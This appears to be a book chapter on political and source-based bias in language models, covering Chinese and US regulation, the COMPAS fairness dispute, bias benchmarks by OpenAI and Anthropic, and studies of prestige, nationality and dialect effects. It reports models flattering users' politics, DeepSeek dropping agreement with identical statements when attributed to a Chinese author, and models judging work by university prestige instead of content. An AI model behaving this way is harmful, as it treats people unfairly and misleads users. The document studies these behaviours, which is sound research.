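China regulates the views that models may express. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and have prohibited content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard turned these principles into tests, and its successor took effect as a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, developers had to reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it was illegal or harmful. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions included some about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't comply by making the model refuse all questions about politics.

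A government's rules can affect what a chatbot will discuss. In January 2025, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek told people who asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square that the subject was beyond its scope. Chinese companies have their chatbots refuse such questions because they can't legally offer the service otherwise. Critics call the refusals censorship, and both descriptions can be true. A company can train the model to refuse and also put a filter around it, so someone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere may get different answers from someone using the company's app.

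The United States has no comparable rule for models sold to the public, but it has set conditions for those the federal government buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires purchased language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It says that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Although the order requires neutrality, its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a cause associated with the left (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

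In December 2025, White House budget director Vought turned the order into instructions for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directed them to put the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding the model's weights. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

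Agencies have since applied it unevenly. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter about the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, drafted its own clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to the draft.

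The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is much softer. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), it drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires only that contractors make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time, and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking is still to come.

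The executive order remained in force after the softer clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that complying with the White House directives was mandatory. Harper reports that the Pentagon also gave them template wording, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

A commentary in Lawfare argues that the budget office's memo is too weak because it lets sellers evaluate themselves and exempts existing contracts. The second point is somewhat overstated, since the memo directs agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Buyl and colleagues worry instead that governments can abuse any neutrality rule because nobody can define neutrality. They would rather make companies disclose the choices that affect a model's politics. The memo also requires some of this disclosure, but only to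 the agency and not to the public.

The order is also difficult to apply because it forbids only what developers do intentionally. An agency that tests a model's answers may find a leaning, but the answers won't show whether anyone intended it, as with the two assistants biased against the harbour levy. System prompts are better evidence of intention, which is one reason to ask for them. However, Neumann and colleagues warn that reading them can give officials a false sense of control, since a model may not follow its instructions. A company could hand over a neutral prompt with a model that had picked up a political leaning from raters, and might not know about the leaning.

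## When is a leaning a bias, and when is it accuracy?

The American executive order on "woke AI" directs agencies to buy models that are both truthful and ideologically neutral. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a research proposal on the funding website Manifund, points out that the order doesn't explain how to measure these qualities or what to do when they conflict. For example, a model that gives equal support to the claims that the Earth is flat and that it is round is neutral but inaccurate. We need a standard for what an output should have been before we can call it distorted.

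Suppose a council asks an AI assistant about its planned harbour levy, and the assistant replies that the levy will do the port little harm and is worth trying. Similar levies elsewhere have cut traffic by about 2 per cent. Seven in ten residents oppose this one, while eight in ten port economists support it. The evidence supports the claim about harm, but it can't settle whether the levy is worth trying, because that depends on how people value the revenue and the lost traffic. The answer leans towards the levy when compared with public opinion, but is about right when compared with expert opinion. To find out whether the assistant treats both sides equally, the council would need a different test, such as asking for the best case for the levy and the best case against it, then comparing the two.

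Each of these standards has gaps. Public opinion differs between countries and changes over time, and the public can be wrong about traffic. Economists know more than most people about ports, but their support for the levy also reflects a view about who should pay for the harbour. Equal treatment can be applied without knowing the right answer, but there is more than one way to treat people equally. The best-known dispute about a biased algorithm was over which of two ways to use.

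### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software from Northpointe that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters matched the scores to later criminal records. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table covers the 6,150 Black and white defendants in their main comparison.

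| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, because roughly six in ten people in each group who received one went on to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this reflected the perspective of Northpointe's customers, who were mainly judges. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting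 a higher-risk rating anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the software could not have satisfied both sides. If p is a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

People who reoffend and receive a higher-risk rating make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of these correct ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong higher-risk ratings. Dividing the share of the group with wrong higher-risk ratings by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

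Suppose the software rates two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 per cent of the people who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the software flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of its flags are right, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so it flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who don't, which is a false positive rate of 0.17. The software meets Northpointe's standard because its PPV is the same in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the group with the higher base rate.

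The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the software never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score implies the same risk in every group, then in general the groups can't have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

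A designer can still choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level while keeping its predictive value for them at the white level of 59 per cent, it would have to rate about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended as low-risk, compared with 28 per cent in the actual data. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But then two defendants with the same score could get different ratings because of their race.

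How a rating is used also matters. A false positive harms the defendant if it leads to longer detention, but it may benefit them if the score is used to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, as it is at some American agencies.

More accurate records might not end the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. A deeper problem is that the data records arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the FBI's 2015 figures. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Arrest is then a flawed label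 for reoffending, as cost was for illness in the hospital software, and a prediction can match the arrest records but still be wrong about who reoffends.

### Does training for truth remove a political leaning?

Political opinions are harder still to judge, because many of them have no later outcome to check them against. A developer might hope to avoid the problem by rewarding a model only for telling the truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested whether this would produce a politically balanced reward model in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024).

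Researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The human raters could have caused this, so the researchers trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements instead. These pairs came from four collections: facts from Wikipedia, school-style science, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and obvious everyday facts. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and the larger models usually did so more strongly.

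A keyword search found political content in about 2 per cent of one collection of training data and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the team removed it before training. To check whether true statements and left-leaning statements merely shared a style, such as using "not" less often, they also trained a crude model that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar leaning when trained on the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but not consistently when trained on the other three collections. Style therefore explains at most part of the result.

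The leaning could instead have come from Pythia. Ceron and colleagues counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in its training corpus, the Pile, and the reward models were trained starting from Pythia. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models keep values from the language models they are built on, which makes this explanation more plausible, though they did not repeat the truth experiment. Similarly, an outside researcher quoted by MIT News suggested that language models store concepts in a tangled way, so training for one purpose can bring out an unrelated bias. Building reward models on several model families and training them on the same true and false statements would help test whether the leaning came from Pythia.

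The results by topic make it hard to accept greater accuracy as the full explanation for the left-leaning statements' advantage. That advantage was about 0.23 points of reward on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where scientific evidence is more relevant. On the death penalty, the right-leaning statements were ahead by 0.15. These figures add the study's overall effect to its effect for each topic. Many of the test statements were also not factual claims. One was that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen, which most readers will agree with but no experiment could show to be true.

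The 2024 result therefore doesn't show that the truth leans left. The case for an evidence-based tilt must start instead from the fact that some political groups reject well-established findings more often than others. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation. If one party's supporters more often deny that humans are warming the climate, an accurate model will agree with the other party more often on that subject. A developer could make the model agree with both parties equally often only by making it less accurate.

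Critics reply that this argument covers much less than its supporters claim. Warming is a fact, but whether a country should tax carbon also depends on how much it values growth, future generations and freedom from government. A model can also get every fact right and still favour one side by mentioning some facts and leaving out others. A developer who calls all of the model's answers "accurate", including those on policy, has made value judgements without admitting it.

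Accuracy could explain part of a leaning. Suppose a questionnaire asks a model to side with the left or the right on 100 questions. Twenty depend on facts, and the evidence supports the left on 14 of them and the right on six. The other 80 depend on values. A model that follows the evidence and splits the value questions evenly will side with the left 54 times. If a real model does so 75 times, the evidence accounts for four of the 25 answers beyond an even split. Critics who call the leaning a bias would be right about most of it, but a developer who forced the total down to 50 would introduce an error. In practice, people disagree about which questions are factual, and how they classify a question can change when a scientific issue becomes political.

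### Tests that have their own tilt

A political test can also misplace the centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as living in a city that installs AI cameras to stop muggings. Three LLM judges scored the answers on ten traits. Five traits, such as egalitarianism, counted as left-leaning, and five, such as attachment to tradition, as right-leaning. The combined score ran from −100 for the right to +100 for the left.

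To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan had them score three control answers. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5, well onto the left-leaning side of zero. Khetan and Khetan had chosen judges from three rival companies for their different leanings, but the judges' scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that their zero is in the right place.

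Khetan and Khetan attribute the result to how the judges interpret neutrality, but the scoring scheme could produce much of it. Each trait gets a mark from 0 to 20. The scheme subtracts 10 and multiplies by a weight, which is positive for left-leaning traits and negative for right-leaning ones. "Nuanced pragmatism", the tendency to balance competing values, has a weight of +0.875, while "moral certainty" has a weight of −1. Suppose an answer takes no side on anything and gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and 10 for everything else. It earns 8 × 0.875 = 7 points for pragmatism and −6 × −1 = 6 for its lack of certainty, which puts it 13 points to the left.

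In the paper's breakdown by trait, seven models averaged between 14 and 28, and Grok averaged −18. (A separate summary gives different averages, from 25 to 39 for the seven and −8 for Grok.) If 15.5 is the real centre, Gemini is almost perfectly balanced at 14.2, and Claude, at 27.6, is only 12 points to the left. Pragmatism and certainty account for 7.7 of Grok's 17.8 points to the right, so a good part of its score reflects how confidently it spoke. A single control answer is too little evidence to locate the centre precisely, but it is enough to doubt that the centre is zero.

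Using people as judges replaces the rubric with public opinion. Khetan and Khetan cite a 2025 survey of more than 10,000 Americans by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, which found a significant left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models tested. The survey is good evidence of how the models' answers strike Americans, but it can't show whether the answers were inaccurate, or how they would strike voters in a country with a different political centre.

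A report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, acknowledges that critics can call any test of political bias badly calibrated. It combines four methods into a single score, which will help if the methods err in different directions, but not if they all err in the same direction.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define even-handedness

Two of the largest developers published their own tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults in each answer:

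- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the company reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Heated liberal questions drew more biased answers than heated conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a model's score is hard to interpret without comparing it to theirs. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

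Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test separately measures how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. The even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

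The tests can disagree about the same model. Suppose an assistant writes a brilliant essay for the harbour levy and a dull one against it. Either essay would do well on OpenAI's test, because the user asked for one side, but the pair would fail Anthropic's. An assistant that enthusiastically agrees with every user could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it flatters both sides equally, but it would lose marks on OpenAI's test for amplifying the users' views.

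Each company used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. The comparison between companies was also not quite equal, because Claude ran with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, although Gemini still scored highest.

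Neither test measures accuracy directly. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, complained that OpenAI never really defined bias and was mostly trying to control the model's manner. The criticism is fair, since a model could avoid all five faults and still get its facts wrong. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate, but its test rewards similarly strong evidence on both sides, so a model could lose marks for accurately presenting lopsided evidence. In April 2026, an Anthropic update on election safeguards reported a test more closely related to accuracy, which checked whether models looked up current information. On questions about the American midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent.

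### Should developers declare a standpoint instead?

Some researchers think developers should stop aiming for neutrality. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model's output always reflects some position, built up through its training text, raters, instructions and conversation with the user. They say a neutral tone is also a position, and that it misleads people into trusting the model more than they should. They discuss a proposal by Conti and Seele for an "AI positionality statement", in which programmers would tell users their assumptions and political biases. Some projects already state a perspective. Te Hiku Media builds Māori language models under a licence that treats the text as a treasure belonging to the community, and the training data for the Dutch model GPT-NL is meant to reflect a European viewpoint.

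A language model might offer a view from everywhere rather than a view from nowhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Neuman's argument that a model contains representations of many social identities without living as any of them, which could give it a moral standpoint that no person has. But a model trained mostly on English web text does not represent everyone equally, and its developers decide which perspectives it will normally use.

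Even if no position is neutral, researchers can still measure how unequally a model treats two sides. If it answers equally worded requests with 600 words of evidence for a levy and 150 against it, that difference exists wherever the political centre lies. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures how paired answers differ in tone and framing, and in depth and engagement, then trains models to reduce both kinds of difference.

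Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, also avoid having to find the political centre. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news events, with and without information about the user's politics, and used judges' scores to measure how far each answer moved. If the judges place every answer two points too far left, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. This works only if the judges' bias stays the same across conditions, which the team assumes. The judges agreed closely on the models' usual stances but less well on the size of the shifts, with correlations as low as 0.38 when users disclosed both an identity and an opinion.

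Paired tests do involve a choice of position, because someone must choose which two sides to compare. Anthropic's tests mostly reflect current American politics, so a model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still neglect views that neither party holds. Developers should state that choice. But stating a model's standpoint doesn't replace testing it, because models commonly fail to follow the written principles their developers give them, as Murray-Rust and colleagues themselves note.

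Declaring a standpoint also helps some people more than others. A reader of an assistant's essay on the levy can allow for a leaning that the developer has disclosed, but an applicant who loses marks because of the same leaning can't correct for it, and probably had no say in which model the foundation used. The foundation could give the model a matching proposal with the politics reversed and compare the scores.

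## Does a model judge an idea differently when it is told who proposed it?

Suppose the foundation's model scores proposals out of 100, and the text of the water-filter proposal merits 70. Before reading the proposal, the model predicts from its training that a Stanford team will score about 75 and a University of Malawi team about 60. Statisticians call a prediction made before looking at the evidence a prior. If the model gives the text 80 per cent of the weight and the prior 20 per cent, the Stanford version scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 = 71, and the Malawi version scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68.

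A language model's scores can behave as if it had worked out this sum, although it doesn't literally do so. This can happen because the model learned from text in which famous universities and praise often appear together, and everything in the prompt affects its score, including the line about the university.

### When is it reasonable to use the source?

Mixing can make scores more accurate. Suppose the quality of proposals from each university varies around its average by 10 points (one standard deviation), and the model's reading of a single text is typically off by 5. The weight on the text that makes the typical error smallest is

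weight = spread² / (spread² + reading error²) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

With this weight, the typical error falls from 5 points to about 4.5. If the model's reading is typically off by 10 points instead of 5, the best weight on the text is only 0.5. The typical error then falls from 10 to about 7, but the gap between the Stanford and Malawi versions grows from 3 points to 7.5. A source cue should therefore matter most when the text is hard for the model to judge, as with a proposal in an unfamiliar field.

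All of this assumes that the priors are right. If proposals from Malawi are as good on average as those from Stanford, the model is taking 3 points off each one without justification. Even if the priors are right, an excellent proposal from Malawi loses the same 3 points as a poor one, and improving the text doesn't remove the deduction.

Whether the model should consider the university also depends on the task. The university may help predict whether a team will finish the work, but if the foundation asks the model to rate the text alone, a score that depends on the university doesn't measure what the foundation asked for. And if someone else at the foundation scores the team's record, the university counts twice.

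### Harvard, Bridgewater State and the same ten papers

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran a test like the foundation's on ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading American scientific journal. They credited each paper to invented authors, using 40 names that signalled different genders and ethnic groups. They listed these invented authors as working at Harvard, Stanford, or a much less prestigious public university in one of the same two states, either Bridgewater State in Massachusetts or California State University, Stanislaus.

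GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both editor and reviewer. As editor, it scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As reviewer, it gave its own score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper. The team ran every combination of paper, name and university 50 times and added some runs with no author, for a total of 402,500 responses.

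GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier drafts or press coverage. The team therefore first changed the papers' titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them.

The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0 per cent lower as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer. Both differences are less than one point out of 100. If the model's priors for the two kinds of university were 15 points apart, as in the foundation example, it would be giving the university only about 7 per cent of the weight.

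The effect on editors' scores was small but reliable. It appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7 per cent. The team ran 65 tests on separate fields, which gives about a 96 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, the editors' penalty remained statistically significant in all three areas, but the reviewers' penalty remained so only in the physical sciences.

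Prestige affected rejections less reliably. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2 per cent of papers from the less prestigious universities, against an overall average of 6.7 per cent, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The editor's rejection rate stayed close to 10 per cent, as it would if the model nearly always rejected the same one of the ten papers and accepted the other nine, whoever wrote them. All ten had already been published in a selective journal, so few were likely to be borderline. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, which seems plausible, but they didn't test any.

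One effect on rejections did remain significant after correction. Women were at more of a disadvantage relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations and 0.6 per cent in reviewers' scores. Averaged over all universities, gender and race changed scores by 0.3 per cent or less.

To examine the priors themselves, the team had another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. It gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to people at the prestigious universities, although in reality tenure is more common at American institutions that do less research. It also gave tenure to 31.1 per cent of the women and 54.6 per cent of the men, compared with 40.8 and 53.7 per cent in national figures. This evidence is indirect, because a different model scored the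 papers, but it suggests that such models' strong expectations about universities can be wrong.

Howell and colleagues call the prestige effect a bias because the papers were identical, so the university was no evidence of their quality. But only the researchers knew the papers were identical. The model saw one paper at a time, and a laboratory's reputation may be evidence of how carefully it does its experiments. A better reason to call the effect a bias is that the model was asked about the manuscript, which it could read, and its priors may be inaccurate anyway.

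Human reviewers favour prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding who wrote each paper lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. The evidence on gender is more mixed, and a study of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women. No human reviewers scored the ten *PNAS* papers under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini is more or less biased towards prestige than human reviewers are.

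Other audits that the team reviews found similar effects. Language models rated economics papers higher when the papers bore the names of prominent men or elite institutions, and nine models that reviewed machine-learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Effects of gender and race are smaller, vary between models and are sometimes reversed. Howell and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models to avoid sexism and racism, but not to ignore a famous university.

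### When the author is "a person from China"

Nationality can have a much larger effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large to write short statements of the right position on 24 topics, including mask-wearing, climate policy and Taiwan. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, so the four models produced 4,800 in all.

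Each model then rated its agreement with each statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In one, the prompt did not mention an author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When no author was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writing model and rating model. The models were rating what similar models had called the right position, so there was little for them to disagree with. They diverged more on Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 92 per cent with its own statements but only 56 per cent with Grok's.

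When the prompt identified the author as a person from China, all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's average agreement fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by 24.4 on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's fall could have been due to chance.

Some individual statements lost almost all of the model's support:

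| Statement | Rater | "A person" | With nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign, independent state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Ukraine's cause is just and Russia is at fault | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The press should be independent | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Everyone should have publicly funded health care | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

The mixing account can't explain these falls. If the text counts for 80 per cent of the score and merits 85, even a prior of zero only lowers it to 68. A model that gives a zero must have stopped scoring the text.

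DeepSeek's explanations suggest why the author's nationality affected its judgment. When it was told that "a person" had written the Taiwan statement, it commented on how coherent the argument was. When it was told the person was from China, it objected that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. Grok similarly objected that public health care didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models expect people to share their government's position, and rate a statement lower when it doesn't.

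The pattern across topics supports this better than it supports a general dislike of Chinese authors. Naming a Chinese author brought no visible penalty on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed very slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with statements given no author. Post-training could also have taught DeepSeek to follow official Chinese positions whenever China comes up. In one example, it rated a statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 50 per cent with no author and at 0 per cent when the prompt falsely attributed it to DeepSeek itself.

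A good test of the explanation would be to give the models statements that support Beijing's position. If the models are responding to whether an opinion fits its author, their agreement should stay the same or even rise when the author is Chinese. The existing examples are extreme cases that the researchers picked, and each model rated each statement only once per condition, so part of the fall in agreement with any one statement could be random. The averages are safer evidence because they cover many statements. DeepSeek's 24-point fall, for example, is an average over 600.

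By comparison, whether the prompt attributed a statement to a person or a language model changed agreement by less than one point in either direction. Judges may still favour machine-written text when it is unlabelled.

Both studies used old models. The version of GPT-4o-mini that Howell and colleagues tested dates from July 2024, and the four models that Germani and Spitale tested date from November 2024 to January 2025.

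### Choosing who gets a dataset

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on access to research. The models played a professor who could send a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV to only one of two people. The two requests were the same except that one person came from one of 80 countries in the "Global South" and the other from one of 32 in the "Global North". These terms roughly separate poorer countries from richer ones, though the southern list included Qatar and Singapore.

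The researchers had first tried single requests, and every model approved all of them. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose.

| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate if both countries were equally rich |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

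The three large models mostly seemed to favor the person from the poorer country. Their odds of choosing the person from the Global South were nine to ten times lower when that person's country was ten times richer. The two small models preferred the person from the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes. Across all five models, naming the southerner first multiplied that person's odds of being chosen by 4.5, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

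In their explanations, models tended to mention limited resources and barriers to access when they chose someone from the Global South, and strong academic traditions and established networks when they chose someone from the Global North. They wrote these explanations after choosing, so the stated reasons may not be what led to the choices.

People have shown the opposite preference from the large models. In an earlier email experiment that AlDahoul and colleagues describe, researchers were less likely to send paywalled articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. But those researchers were answering real emails, while the models were choosing between two strangers, so the results are hard to compare directly.

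Nobody asked the large models who did better research, so their choices don't mean that they would score a Malawian proposal higher than an identical one from Stanford. The word "Malawi" could raise a team's chance of getting a free article and still lower the score for its water filter, because a model may associate the country with both need and weaker research. A foundation that wants to help poorer countries might welcome the first effect, but it should decide for itself whether to favor them.

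Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model identified in any of these studies, and it is no longer among Anthropic's latest. The results show that models more recent than those in the peer-review and Taiwan studies still respond differently depending on a person's country, but not whether these models have the same leanings when they judge papers or political statements.

### Dialect and accent

Hiding names and universities is one way to keep a model from judging a proposal by its source, but the writing style can still reveal something about the author.

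In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair had one tweet in African-American Vernacular English and a Standard American English version that paid annotators had written to mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

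Even when the models saw one tweet at a time, all three generally rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gap was largest on traits related to expression. The effect size was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation" but below 0.2 for "determination".

When the models were given both tweets together, the gaps mostly grew, and DeepSeek's average effect size rose by 52 per cent. A likely reason is that two tweets with the same meaning give a model little to compare except the dialect. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side gaps even larger for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Other versions of Llama had smaller side-by-side gaps when the prompt did not name the dialect, so the increase may not be universal.

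The foundation's paired test scores each version of a proposal separately, so it could understate the bias if the model is actually used to compare two proposals side by side and pick one.

The annotators may have tidied the tweets as they translated them, so some of the gap could reflect neatness rather than dialect. That might partly justify lower ratings for articulateness, but not higher ratings for stupidity. The study also tested judgments of traits, not of an argument's quality, so the effect on a research proposal could be larger or smaller.

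Comparing only these two varieties also makes it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to race or to the dialect's prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to separate the two effects. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that they wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They found that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes, based on more than half a million scores.

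Some models also take speech as input, so they can react to an accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested them with recordings of people who had different first languages. Accent made the most difference when the models gave advice and the least when they reviewed a candidate, with average scores of 8.25 and 1.97 on the study's measure of bias. With only 24 speakers, individual voices may have affected those scores, but a separate set of recordings showed the same pattern.

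### Condemning others for using the same information

Asking a model whether it uses source cues won't reveal much. In the gatekeeping study, Claude refused to choose in 3.3 per cent of cases, typically on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination. In the rest, the country's income strongly predicted its choice.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied a similar inconsistency in GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). They told each model that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and one as a flight attendant, and asked which was which. Both models answered that the man was more likely to be the pilot. The researchers then told the models that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, and both models revised their estimates roughly as required by Bayes' rule,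 the formula for combining a prior with new evidence. The prior here is a base rate, the share of pilots who are men.

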